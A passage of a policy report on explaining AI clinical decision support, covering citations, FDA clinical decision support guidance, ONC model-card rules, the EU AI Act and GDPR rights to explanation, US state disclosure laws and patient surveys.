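A citation can expose an error only if the source contains something that would contradict a wrong answer. In the first section's example, a chatbot counts the old point for female sex and so overstates what the European guideline advises for a 72-year-old woman. If it links to the guideline's scoring table, her doctor can see that sex no longer counts. It might instead link to a page saying that anticoagulants prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation. That page is relevant and correct, but it could reassure her doctor without helping them tell whether she has 1 point or 2.

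The reader also has to understand what the source shows. The scoring table might be enough for a doctor, but the patient may not know that the chatbot counted her sex. Sources for trivia questions are easier to understand, because anyone can compare two population figures.

Outside medicine, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested citations that show the steps behind a claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* describes their chatbot, which analyses visits to a website. When a user points at a figure, such as the share of shoppers who abandon their carts, the chatbot shows which visits it selected and how it calculated the result. Like MYCIN's HOW command, this relies on a record of what the program did. In two experiments with 90 people each, participants rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation, and incorrect claims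 as less accurate.

That is the pattern we would hope for, but the groups were small and participants rated claims without acting on them. The closest medical equivalent would be a statement drawn from a patient's record. If an assistant says that a patient's kidney function has fallen by a third since March, it could show both test results, their dates and the calculation. Doing this for a recommendation to start a drug would be much harder, because the recommendation also depends on medical evidence and on what the patient wants.

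Agnoli and colleagues want to teach people to check AI Overviews carefully against the cited pages. Opening the links would help, but CORA's physicians read every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and still saw support for a wrong answer in nearly half of the cases where they had been right. Training would probably have to teach people to ask whether the passage would read the same if the answer were wrong.

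## What must developers explain to clinicians under the law?

American device law lets a clinician's own checking replace government checking, provided the software shows her what to check. Yet physicians using CORA misjudged many of its answers even after reading the passages behind them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act took some clinical decision support out of that definition. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

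1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. (Software that advises patients can't use this exemption.)
4. Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

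Developers have to meet Criterion 4 only if they want their software to be exempt from device regulation. A company that wants to keep its method secret can sell the software as a device and follow the device rules. Software that explains its recommendations well is still a device if it fails another criterion. For example, an X-ray classifier is a device even if it provides a heat map to explain its output, because it analyses images.

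In effect, the law offers a choice between the two sides of the old argument about black boxes. A developer can satisfy the FDA that an opaque system is safe and effective, roughly as London would want, or it can give clinicians enough information to judge the system for themselves. (The FDA's review is often lighter than London's ideal, since many devices reach the market by showing that they are equivalent to an older one.)

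### What the FDA recommends for Criterion 4

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give clinicians:

- the intended use, including which professionals should use it and for which patients;
- the inputs it needs, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the clinical studies that validated it;
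- the relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted test result.

Most of what developers must explain is system documentation. The FDA wants a doctor to be able to judge whether the people in the data resemble her own patients, and whether the developers tested the system on data they hadn't used to build it. It also wants her to see how the software applied its logic to a particular patient, for instance by matching the patient's record to the criteria in a guideline, and to know the guideline's date or version. A CHA2DS2-VA calculator could show all this on one screen, and a doctor could tell from the version alone whether female sex should add a point.

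The FDA does not accept complexity or trade secrecy as a reason to leave out this background. But it warns against information overload and recommends putting the facts that matter most to the decision first.

Two of the agency's examples show that a tool's legal status can depend on what it tells clinicians about its sources. Both tools search a database of clinical studies and rank approved drugs for a patient, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer tool qualifies for the exemption. It identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and points out the ones that best match the patient. The depression tool is a device, because it doesn't provide the full reports, identify the closest studies or give the warnings from the drugs' labels.

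A third example is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer tells doctors that the algorithm learned from 100,000 cases at ten clinical sites, but the tool still fails. Doctors can't see which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the validation data were independent, how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. A ranked list of Shapley values might identify those variables, but doctors would still have to guess why each one mattered.

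The guidance isn't binding, and a developer may meet the criterion in another way. The larger weakness is that the statute's test is what the software is *intended* to enable. A developer doesn't have to show that clinicians actually review the basis for a recommendation, or that reviewing it helps them reject bad advice. The FDA says that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but it doesn't recommend a trial of whether clinicians rely on the software appropriately. This is a serious omission, because clinicians in the experiments often followed wrong advice that came with an explanation.

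### Why urgent tools fail

In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet Criterion 4 because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency also says that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it lists every test result behind the alert. So is a program that analyses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre.

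The reasoning is sound, but the boundary is unclear. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events may avoid FDA oversight, while one that estimates the risk for the next 24 hours may not. Software that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant also may avoid oversight. Software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings counts as time-critical, although the example gives no time horizon. The developer of a seven-day forecast would therefore have to guess whether it counts as time-critical.

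### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The FDA published its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022. The agency treated a single specific answer as a directive, not a recommendation, so software that gave one failed Criterion 3. Software that produced a risk score for a particular disease failed for the same reason. As a result, many simple calculators did not qualify for the exemption.

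The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails Criterion 3. But since January 2026, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency has exercised enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules. The software is still legally a device, and the agency could change this policy.

Before 2026, software that gave one answer was a device however well the developer explained its answer. Now a developer of such software can avoid oversight if the clinician can review the basis for the answer, so explanation matters more. It is less clear how a developer would show that no other option was appropriate, since doctors often disagree about which options are.

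The other change concerns urgency. The FDA no longer considers time pressure under Criterion 3 but still does under Criterion 4, according to Faruq and Deoras's (2026) slides for an FDA briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The 6 January version of the guidance had kept some of the old wording, so the FDA reissued it on 29 January with that wording deleted. The practical effect of the change is small because software has to meet all four criteria, and enforcement discretion doesn't extend to tools that fail Criterion 4.

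### An LLM that recommends an antibiotic

None of the examples in the guidance mentions an LLM, so here is one that does. Suppose the 72-year-old woman from the first section now takes the anticoagulant warfarin and comes to a clinic with symptoms of a simple urinary infection. An LLM-based assistant reads her record, searches a set of guidelines and recommends the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. Its answer links to a guideline and to the drug's official label. It includes a warning that a common alternative, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, can strengthen the effect of warfarin and cause bleeding. It also includes a note that her last kidney test is a year old, because nitrofurantoin is unsuitable for people with poor kidney function.

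In a similar FDA example, software recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules against single-answer tools like this. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would be a device that the FDA oversees. The assistant uses only text and ordinary test results, so most of the argument would be about Criterion 4.

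| What the FDA looks for | What the assistant could show | Would it satisfy the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | For doctors treating adults with simple urinary infections | Yes, but "any medical question" would be doubtful |
| Enough time to review | The patient can wait while the doctor reads | Yes, but not for suspected sepsis |
| Inputs | Symptoms, allergies, current drugs and kidney test, with dates | Yes, if the list is complete |
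| Sources | The guideline's edition and the drug label, in full | Yes, if the doctor can open them |
| Unknowns | The kidney test is a year old | Yes, if the software checks for gaps every time |
| Method and data | An LLM with a search tool; the training text is undisclosed | Disputed |
| Validation | Exam scores, or a study of its antibiotic choices | Disputed |
| How the logic applied to her | A paragraph that the LLM generated | Disputed |

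Much of the dispute is about the word "basis". It could mean the medical justification for the drug, which a doctor can review by comparing the woman's record with the guideline to see whether nitrofurantoin fits. The FDA seems to have this meaning in mind when it describes matching a patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. But "basis" could also mean whatever led the software to its answer. The mammogram tool failed partly because it lacked a model explanation that showed doctors which variables had influenced it.

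The justification reading is easier to apply, since nobody can yet give a doctor a reliable account of why an LLM chose one drug over another. But under this reading, an assistant that picked a drug because of a misleading old note would still meet the requirement if a good guideline happened to support the choice.

The developer can describe the guidelines that the assistant searches, but probably not the text that trained the LLM, especially if it rents the model from another company. Without that description, a doctor can't judge whether the text represents her patients. The training text may also be a problem under Criterion 2, because the FDA considers medical information to include guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and similar independently verified material. In one FDA example, a tool counts as a device when it bases a diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources.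 A developer would reply that the search tool keeps the LLM to approved guidelines. Altering a retrieved passage, as with the treatment threshold earlier, would test that claim.

Exam scores are poor evidence that an assistant has been validated for use in a real clinic. A study of its choices for urinary infections would be much better, but it would provide little evidence about pneumonia and would be out of date once the developer switched to a new LLM.

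Paywalls could be a problem too. The depression tool failed partly because its users couldn't get the full study reports. An assistant that links to abstracts, or to articles the clinic hasn't paid for, has the same defect.

The developer judges all these points first, because exempt software needs no FDA clearance. But the Health Secretary can bring a type of software back under device law, after a comment period, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

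### The 31 source attributes

Much decision support reaches doctors through the software that holds their patients' records. A different agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), runs a voluntary certification programme for this software. Developers have a strong reason to join, because hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

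In its proposal to change the rules, ONC (2025) writes that the 2012 certification requirements for this software, which predate the current AI boom, included displaying the source or bibliographic citation behind decision support. ONC later decided that machine learning called for more than this. Its HTI-1 rule, published in 2024, replaced the old criterion from 1 January 2025.

Under HTI-1, developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a critical commentary, lists what these covered: the tool's makers and funders, its purpose and intended patients, its risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. People often call a document with this information a model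 card. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

The duty applied to tools that developers supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). It did not require a model card for a chatbot that a doctor opened in a separate browser tab.

HTI-1 and the FDA's Criterion 4 overlap, but they serve different readers.

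| Information | HTI-1 source attributes | FDA's Criterion 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and patients | Yes | Yes |
| Training data and validation | Yes | Yes |
| Who paid for the tool | Yes | Not listed |
| Plans for maintenance and monitoring | Yes | Not listed |
| Missing data for this patient | No | Yes |
| How the logic applied to this patient | No | Yes |

A model card can help a hospital decide whether to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can't use it to find out why the alarm has gone off for a particular patient.

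### HTI-5 and the end of the model card

In December 2025, ONC proposed a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. According to ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the rule would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria, revise seven, and drop the model card requirements.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It scaled back many of its proposals, removing 14 criteria instead of 34, but kept its proposed changes on AI. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes the duties to display source attributes, keep them up to date and manage the risks of predictive tools. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health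 and Human Services*.

According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* adds that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

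It is plausible that clinicians rarely use model cards, since few people open links even when they are reading an answer they asked for, and a doctor on a ward has less time. But by Nonalgorithmic's account, a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some replied that the main readers are the hospital staff who choose software, govern its use and investigate when it goes wrong. These staff can demand a model card as evidence before buying a tool and hold the vendor to it afterwards, so low use at the bedside doesn't measure its value to them.

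The cost figures aren't conclusive either, because they cover the whole rule, including many changes unrelated to AI. Pennic puts the savings at $108.1 million a year, or $1.55 billion in present value if they continue forever, at a discount rate of 7%.

The Cures Act puts many of these tools outside FDA oversight, which weakens the argument for leaving safety to the FDA. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for such tools. That is slightly overstated, because a tool is exempt from FDA oversight only if clinicians can review its basis, and the agency's nonbinding recommendations for this include much of what was on the model card. But no agency checks the documentation before the tool goes on sale. Now that ONC has removed its specific list, developers judge for themselves whether they meet a general standard.

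Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* describes the model cards as narrow but among the few federal transparency guardrails for healthcare AI. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of records software, welcomed several of ONC's adjustments while still studying the rule, though its statement doesn't mention model cards.

Hospitals can still require the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital system may well get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to read them.

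Nonalgorithmic also argues for monitoring. Its best example is Medicare's test of AI that helps decide in advance whether to pay for treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised that to 84%, so reviewers overturned about 58% of the AI's refusals to approve (22 of every 38). A description of the training data would not have revealed this. The public knows it because officials kept records and a lawsuit led to their release.

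### The European Union's AI Act

In the United States, a developer can explain its software to avoid device regulation, whereas under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the duty to explain usually arises because the software is a regulated device.

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess it. The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally requires this assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so most commercial AI for clinical decision support should count as high-risk. A general chatbot may not, if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use.

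Article 13 of the Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that deploying organisations, such as hospitals, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the intended purpose, level of accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and relevant facts about the training, validation and test data. These requirements are similar to the list that ONC has just abolished.

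The article's requirement on model explanations is weaker than people sometimes suppose. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose classifier has no such ability can argue that it has nothing to describe. The provider would still have to show that hospitals can interpret the output, which might mean giving clear error rates rather than a heat map.

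Article 14 requires that the system's design allow the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. However, a hospital could train every radiologist on automation bias and still find that they follow wrong advice as often as before. The Act does not specify how often they should catch wrong advice.

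The device rules still apply alongside the Act. They require instructions for use, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale. A manufacturer can combine the paperwork for both laws in one set of technical documents.

None of the Act's duties for high-risk medical devices applies yet. The duties for AI in regulated products, including these devices, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 August 2028. The Act also classes some health software as high-risk because of its use, such as the triage of emergency patients. For the uses it lists, the Omnibus moves the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

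Medical devices may come under different rules. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply directly. The Commission would instead write AI requirements into the device rules. Supporters say this would avoid duplicate regulation. The effect on clinicians would depend largely on how much of the two articles the device rules kept.

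### Shared principles and the position in Britain

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices: Guiding Principles*. The principles are voluntary and apply to products that are already devices, including the image classifiers that the Cures Act exemption does not cover.

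The three regulators treat transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. Explainability is the part of transparency that concerns the logic. Because the logic need only be communicated "when available", a device can count as transparent even if nobody can explain how it reached a particular result, so long as users know how well it works and for whom.

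The principles go further than the American rules on how and when to communicate. Developers should tailor information to each group that needs it, including patients and buyers, and provide it when it is most useful. For example, a warning that a classifier performs poorly on blurred photographs is more useful on the screen when a doctor uploads one than on page 40 of a manual. Developers should also tell users if an update changes how the device performs.

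Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. AI that qualifies as a medical device there comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which Parliament adopted from older EU directives long before companies sold LLMs to doctors. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission to advise it on a new framework for AI in healthcare, with recommendations planned for 2026.

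## What must patients and the public be told?

Model cards and device instructions go to clinicians and hospitals, and patients rarely see them. The law can give a patient three things: notice that AI was involved, an explanation of a particular decision, and enough information to consent to treatment. A notice can be one line at the top of a message, but an explanation has to address the patient's own case. Information for consent is mostly about the treatment, because the patient needs to know the options and their risks whether a doctor or a program suggested them.

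A patient can get one of these without the others. A clinic could tell the 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation that AI recommended her anticoagulant without telling her why she should take it. Or her doctor could explain the risks of stroke and bleeding well but never mention the AI.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the best-developed right to an explanation. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Decisions based on health data are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Under Article 15, a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information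 about the logic involved".

For years it was unclear how much information that meant. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's software rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which contradicted the rating behind the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers to check the calculation.

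The Court of Justice held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't comply by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the algorithm. It also can't refuse to explain because the system is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

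The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. If an insurer asked an LLM to write a plausible reason for a refusal made by another program, the letter would meet the standard only if the reason matched what the program did.

An insurer can follow the Court's suggestion about different data even if its model is opaque. Suppose it refuses anyone whose predicted yearly stroke risk is above 3%, and the model puts the 72-year-old woman at 4%. The insurer runs the model again without her high blood pressure and gets 2.2%. It can then tell her that she would have been below 3% without this diagnosis, and if the diagnosis is a mistake in her record, she knows what to dispute. However, the insurer chooses which change to report. A different postcode might also have brought her below 3%, but she wouldn't find out if the insurer mentioned only her blood pressure.

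A company that objects to disclosure because of trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court found that an Austrian rule normally denying access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

### When a doctor makes the decision

Most AI-assisted diagnoses fall outside this right because it covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. If a doctor considers the AI's suggestion and reaches her own view, her patient can't use the GDPR to demand an account of the AI's logic.

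But a human signature may not always be enough. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's briefing, describes the Court's 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The judges held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. The same reasoning might apply to a stroke risk score that doctors nearly always follow, though this is an open question because a diagnosis is not a contract and a doctor has professional duties that a phone company lacks. Doctors who often overrule the software, as CORA's physicians did, are more clearly making their own decisions. In a dispute, a hospital's records of how often its doctors override the software would be better evidence than a policy stating that doctors always decide.

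Article 15 of the GDPR gives a patient access to her data even when no automated decision is involved. The Court of Justice of the EU noted that this includes data a company generates about a person. If her hospital stored "yearly stroke risk 4%" in her record, she should normally be able to get that figure, though not the reasons for it.

These rules may change. According to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, the European Commission wants to move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions. The digital rights group EDRi reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

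### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act requires organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems to explain the AI's role in a decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this duty applies when the decision is based on the system's output and significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a person makes the final decision.

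The right in Article 86 doesn't help a patient with a disputed diagnosis, because it covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Diagnostic software is classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it appears in that list.

The list includes some emergency triage systems. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that ranks patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically or diagnosing them. Under Article 86, a patient could therefore have a right to know why she waited four hours but not why the AI classified her scan as normal.

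The rules are just as uneven for insurance. AI that assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance is on the list, so someone refused a policy can ask for an explanation. Examples in the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems exclude claims management, because checking whether a policy covers a claim is different from assessing a person's risk. Yet AI that helps a public authority decide who is eligible for healthcare is on the list. Two people whose payers refuse the same operation could therefore have different rights because one relies on a public scheme and the other on a private insurer. This distinction makes little sense from the patient's side, and it may change before the guidelines are final.

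BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for Article 86. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right to explanation to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR, partly because the right covers so few systems. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. In healthcare, it will probably be used mainly for decisions that a person genuinely reviewed, since the GDPR does not cover those.

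Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* does not list it as postponed. But the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk won't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can enforce the right before then.

### Notice that AI is involved

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this is meant to help people adjust their trust and avoid overreliance.

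Under the guidelines, which aren't binding, it isn't enough for a chatbot's provider to hide a notice in the terms and conditions, call the program an "assistant", or mention only that it "uses LLMs". One clear notice at the start is usually enough, though the Commission thinks periodic reminders will probably be needed for health advice. Providers don't have to give notice when the use of AI is obvious, but they can't rely on this exception for a chatbot that is open to the general public, including children and people with cognitive disabilities. An AI agent that contacts patients for a clinic should disclose both that it is an AI and that it is acting for the clinic.

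None of this applies when a doctor passes on what the AI told her, because the patient is then dealing with the doctor. Software that only trained health professionals use to support diagnosis is also exempt, since they know what it is. Article 26 separately requires that people be told when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but it covers the same Annex III list as Article 86.

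The table applies these rules to three common cases.

| | Doctor's AI-assisted diagnosis | Insurer's automated refusal | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Usually no, unless the doctor merely adopts the output | Yes, if nobody takes a real part in the decision | Usually no, because the user decides what to do |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | No | Only if the person deals with an AI directly | Yes |
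| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes for a refused policy; apparently no for a refused claim | No |

Disclosure rules cover diagnosis least, although it may matter most to the patient. EU law largely leaves it to doctors and national consent rules to determine what patients are told about a diagnosis.

### American state laws

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. In an online chat, the disclaimer must stay visible throughout. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

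Any message that a licensed professional has read and reviewed is also exempt. If an LLM drafts a reply about a patient's kidney test and a nurse approves it, nobody has to tell the patient about the LLM. This makes sense if the nurse checks the draft carefully. But the law includes no test of how carefully she reads it, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that review will catch most errors. The EU guidelines have almost the same exception, for AI outputs that a person has properly reviewed and sent.

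Texas goes further, with a 2025 law that requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review what the AI produces. A second law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's treatment by the date of the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. A doctor in Houston who uses AI to read a scan must therefore tell her patient, but AB 3030 doesn't require this of a doctor in Los Angeles who explains the result herself. Neither Texas law requires an explanation of how the AI reached its conclusion.

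Different rules apply to coverage decisions. California's SB 1120 bars AI from denying care on grounds of medical necessity and requires a physician or another qualified professional to make that decision. The software must also consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not just group data. Arizona has required a medical director to review such denials individually since July 2026.

Insurers also have to give reasons, under rules that predate current AI tools. A California health plan that denies care as medically unnecessary must state its clinical reasons and describe the criteria it used. Federal rules for employer health plans similarly let members see the guideline behind a denial and an explanation of the clinical judgement. In this report's terms, a patient can demand a justification and some of the provenance, whether or not the insurer used AI. These are more useful for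 an appeal than a notice that AI was involved, because a doctor can compare the criteria with the patient's record.

### Does informed consent require disclosure?

A patient who was never told that AI was used in her care might sue, arguing that her consent was not informed. Some American states judge such claims by what a reasonable doctor would have disclosed, and others by what a reasonable patient would have considered important. British courts use a version of the patient test to decide which of a treatment's risks and alternatives should have been disclosed.

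Under either standard, doctors have traditionally had to explain the treatment, not how they came to recommend it. A surgeon doesn't have to mention that she consulted a textbook or a colleague. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen argued in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that existing American doctrine therefore generally doesn't require doctors to disclose their use of AI. His argument is strong when AI is one of several things a doctor considered, but weaker if the patient asks directly, or if the AI largely determines the treatment and its errors are a risk in themselves. For example, a robot that adjusts an operation as it goes is more like part of the treatment than like a textbook the surgeon consulted.

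The "explicit consent" in Article 22 of the GDPR is consent to an automated decision, not to an operation. A patient could agree to let software process her record and still not know enough about the treatment it recommends to consent to it.

### What patients want to know

A court that applies the patient's standard could look to surveys for evidence of what people consider important. In *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024), Platt and colleagues reported on a survey of about 2,000 American adults. About 63% said it was "very true" that they wanted notice when AI was used in their diagnosis or treatment, and only about 5% said it was not true at all. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to say yes, and their answers don't show that they would read the notice or that it would change their decision about treatment.

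In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug and colleagues showed about 1,000 adults in Denmark pairs of imaginary AI systems with different features and asked which they preferred. A doctor's responsibility for the final decision carried the most weight in their choices (46.8%), followed by an explanation of the AI's advice (27.3%) and testing for discrimination (14.8%). These percentages depend on the options offered. If the systems had differed more in accuracy, accuracy would probably have counted for more.

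Two British citizens' juries generally preferred accuracy to explanations when AI was used to diagnose strokes or match kidneys to patients, as van der Veer and colleagues report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in artificial intelligence decision-making* (2021). The 36 jurors heard from experts for several days and then considered cases where a more accurate system was harder to explain. They cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. Jurors who have spent days on the subject are no longer typical of the public, but they have considered how much accuracy might be lost by requiring an explanation.

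Disclosure also lowers satisfaction, although the effect seems to be small. In a 2025 experiment on replies to patients' messages, Cavalier and colleagues asked more than 1,400 people to rate replies written by AI or by a human. People rated their satisfaction with the AI's replies about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had written the reply. Most were satisfied either way. Clinics therefore have little reason to hide their use of AI for fear of upsetting patients.

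These surveys are better evidence that patients want an explanation than of what kind they want. "An explanation" could mean a heat map, a guideline or a five-minute talk with a doctor, and few respondents would have had a particular kind in mind.

### Consumer chatbots

A patient who asks a chatbot at home has no doctor to take responsibility for the advice. Under the US FDA's 2026 guidance, software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, but the detailed test of whether a user can review the basis for a recommendation applies only to software for professionals. For patient software, the agency refers developers to its existing policies and promises to add examples as these tools develop.

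This makes some sense, because patient tools can't use the exemption that the test is for. If the FDA reviewed all of them as devices, it could check their safety and labelling directly. But there are many consumer products it never reviews.

A product's legal status depends on its intended use. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can say that it doesn't intend the chatbot to diagnose anyone. That disclaimer isn't decisive, because the FDA can also consider how the company designs and promotes the product. Still, intended use is easier to prove for an app called a melanoma detector than for a chatbot that will discuss almost anything.

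American medical device regulation also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease, and the FDA chooses not to regulate many low-risk wellness devices. An app that suggests a daily walk would normally be exempt, but one that tells a user her irregular pulse means atrial fibrillation would not.

The FDA also chooses not to enforce device rules against some low-risk medical software. Its policy on mobile apps has long included programs that use a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. That describes much of what people ask chatbots to do. But the policy is a poor guide for them because their advice can change with the user's wording. A checklist gives the same output whenever someone ticks the same boxes, whereas volunteers in Bean and colleagues' study got opposite advice about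 a brain bleed after describing it in slightly different words.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, letting users connect medical records and wellness apps so that answers would reflect their own information. OpenAI said the service was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Anthropic introduced similar connections for Claude that month and said Claude would acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to health professionals.

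These statements give users some information about where the personal facts in an answer come from. If ChatGPT mentions a kidney test, the user can look for it in her own records. The statements give her much less information about the source of the medical advice. An assistant could read the test correctly and then apply an outdated dosing rule from its training text, and neither the connected record nor a reminder to see a doctor would reveal the mistake. She would need to see the guideline and its date next to the recommendation to catch it.

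State law fills only part of the gap. California's AB 3030 applies to healthcare providers, so the same LLM's sentence about a patient's kidneys could carry a disclaimer in a message from her clinic but not in her own chatbot. Since January 2026, another Californian law, AB 489, has barred AI products from implying that they hold a medical licence or that a licensed professional is giving the advice. This doesn't help a patient who already knows she is talking to a machine and wants to know why it told her to halve her dose.

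## How should an explanation be designed so that it can be checked?

Legal rules cover which facts developers must disclose in much more detail than what should appear on the screen beside a recommendation. Professional and international bodies have published principles that touch on what to display. Researchers have also tested specific designs, though often on tasks unrelated to medicine.

### What the principles ask for

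The World Health Organization (WHO) published its main guidance on health AI in 2021, and ITU (2022), the UN's telecommunications agency, later issued its own edition. According to the guidance, AI should be explainable "to the extent possible" and according to the capacity of the person receiving the explanation. That is a goal more than a requirement, since the developer of an opaque model can always reply that nothing more was possible. WHO also accepts that a full explanation may cost some accuracy. (Alex John London, who puts proven accuracy ahead of explanation, sits on its expert group.)

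WHO's guidance is more specific about system documentation. Developers should record the technology's assumptions and limits, how they collected, processed and labelled the data, and how they built the model. WHO also wants them to test the technology where people will use it and check whether the results differ by race, ethnicity, gender and age.

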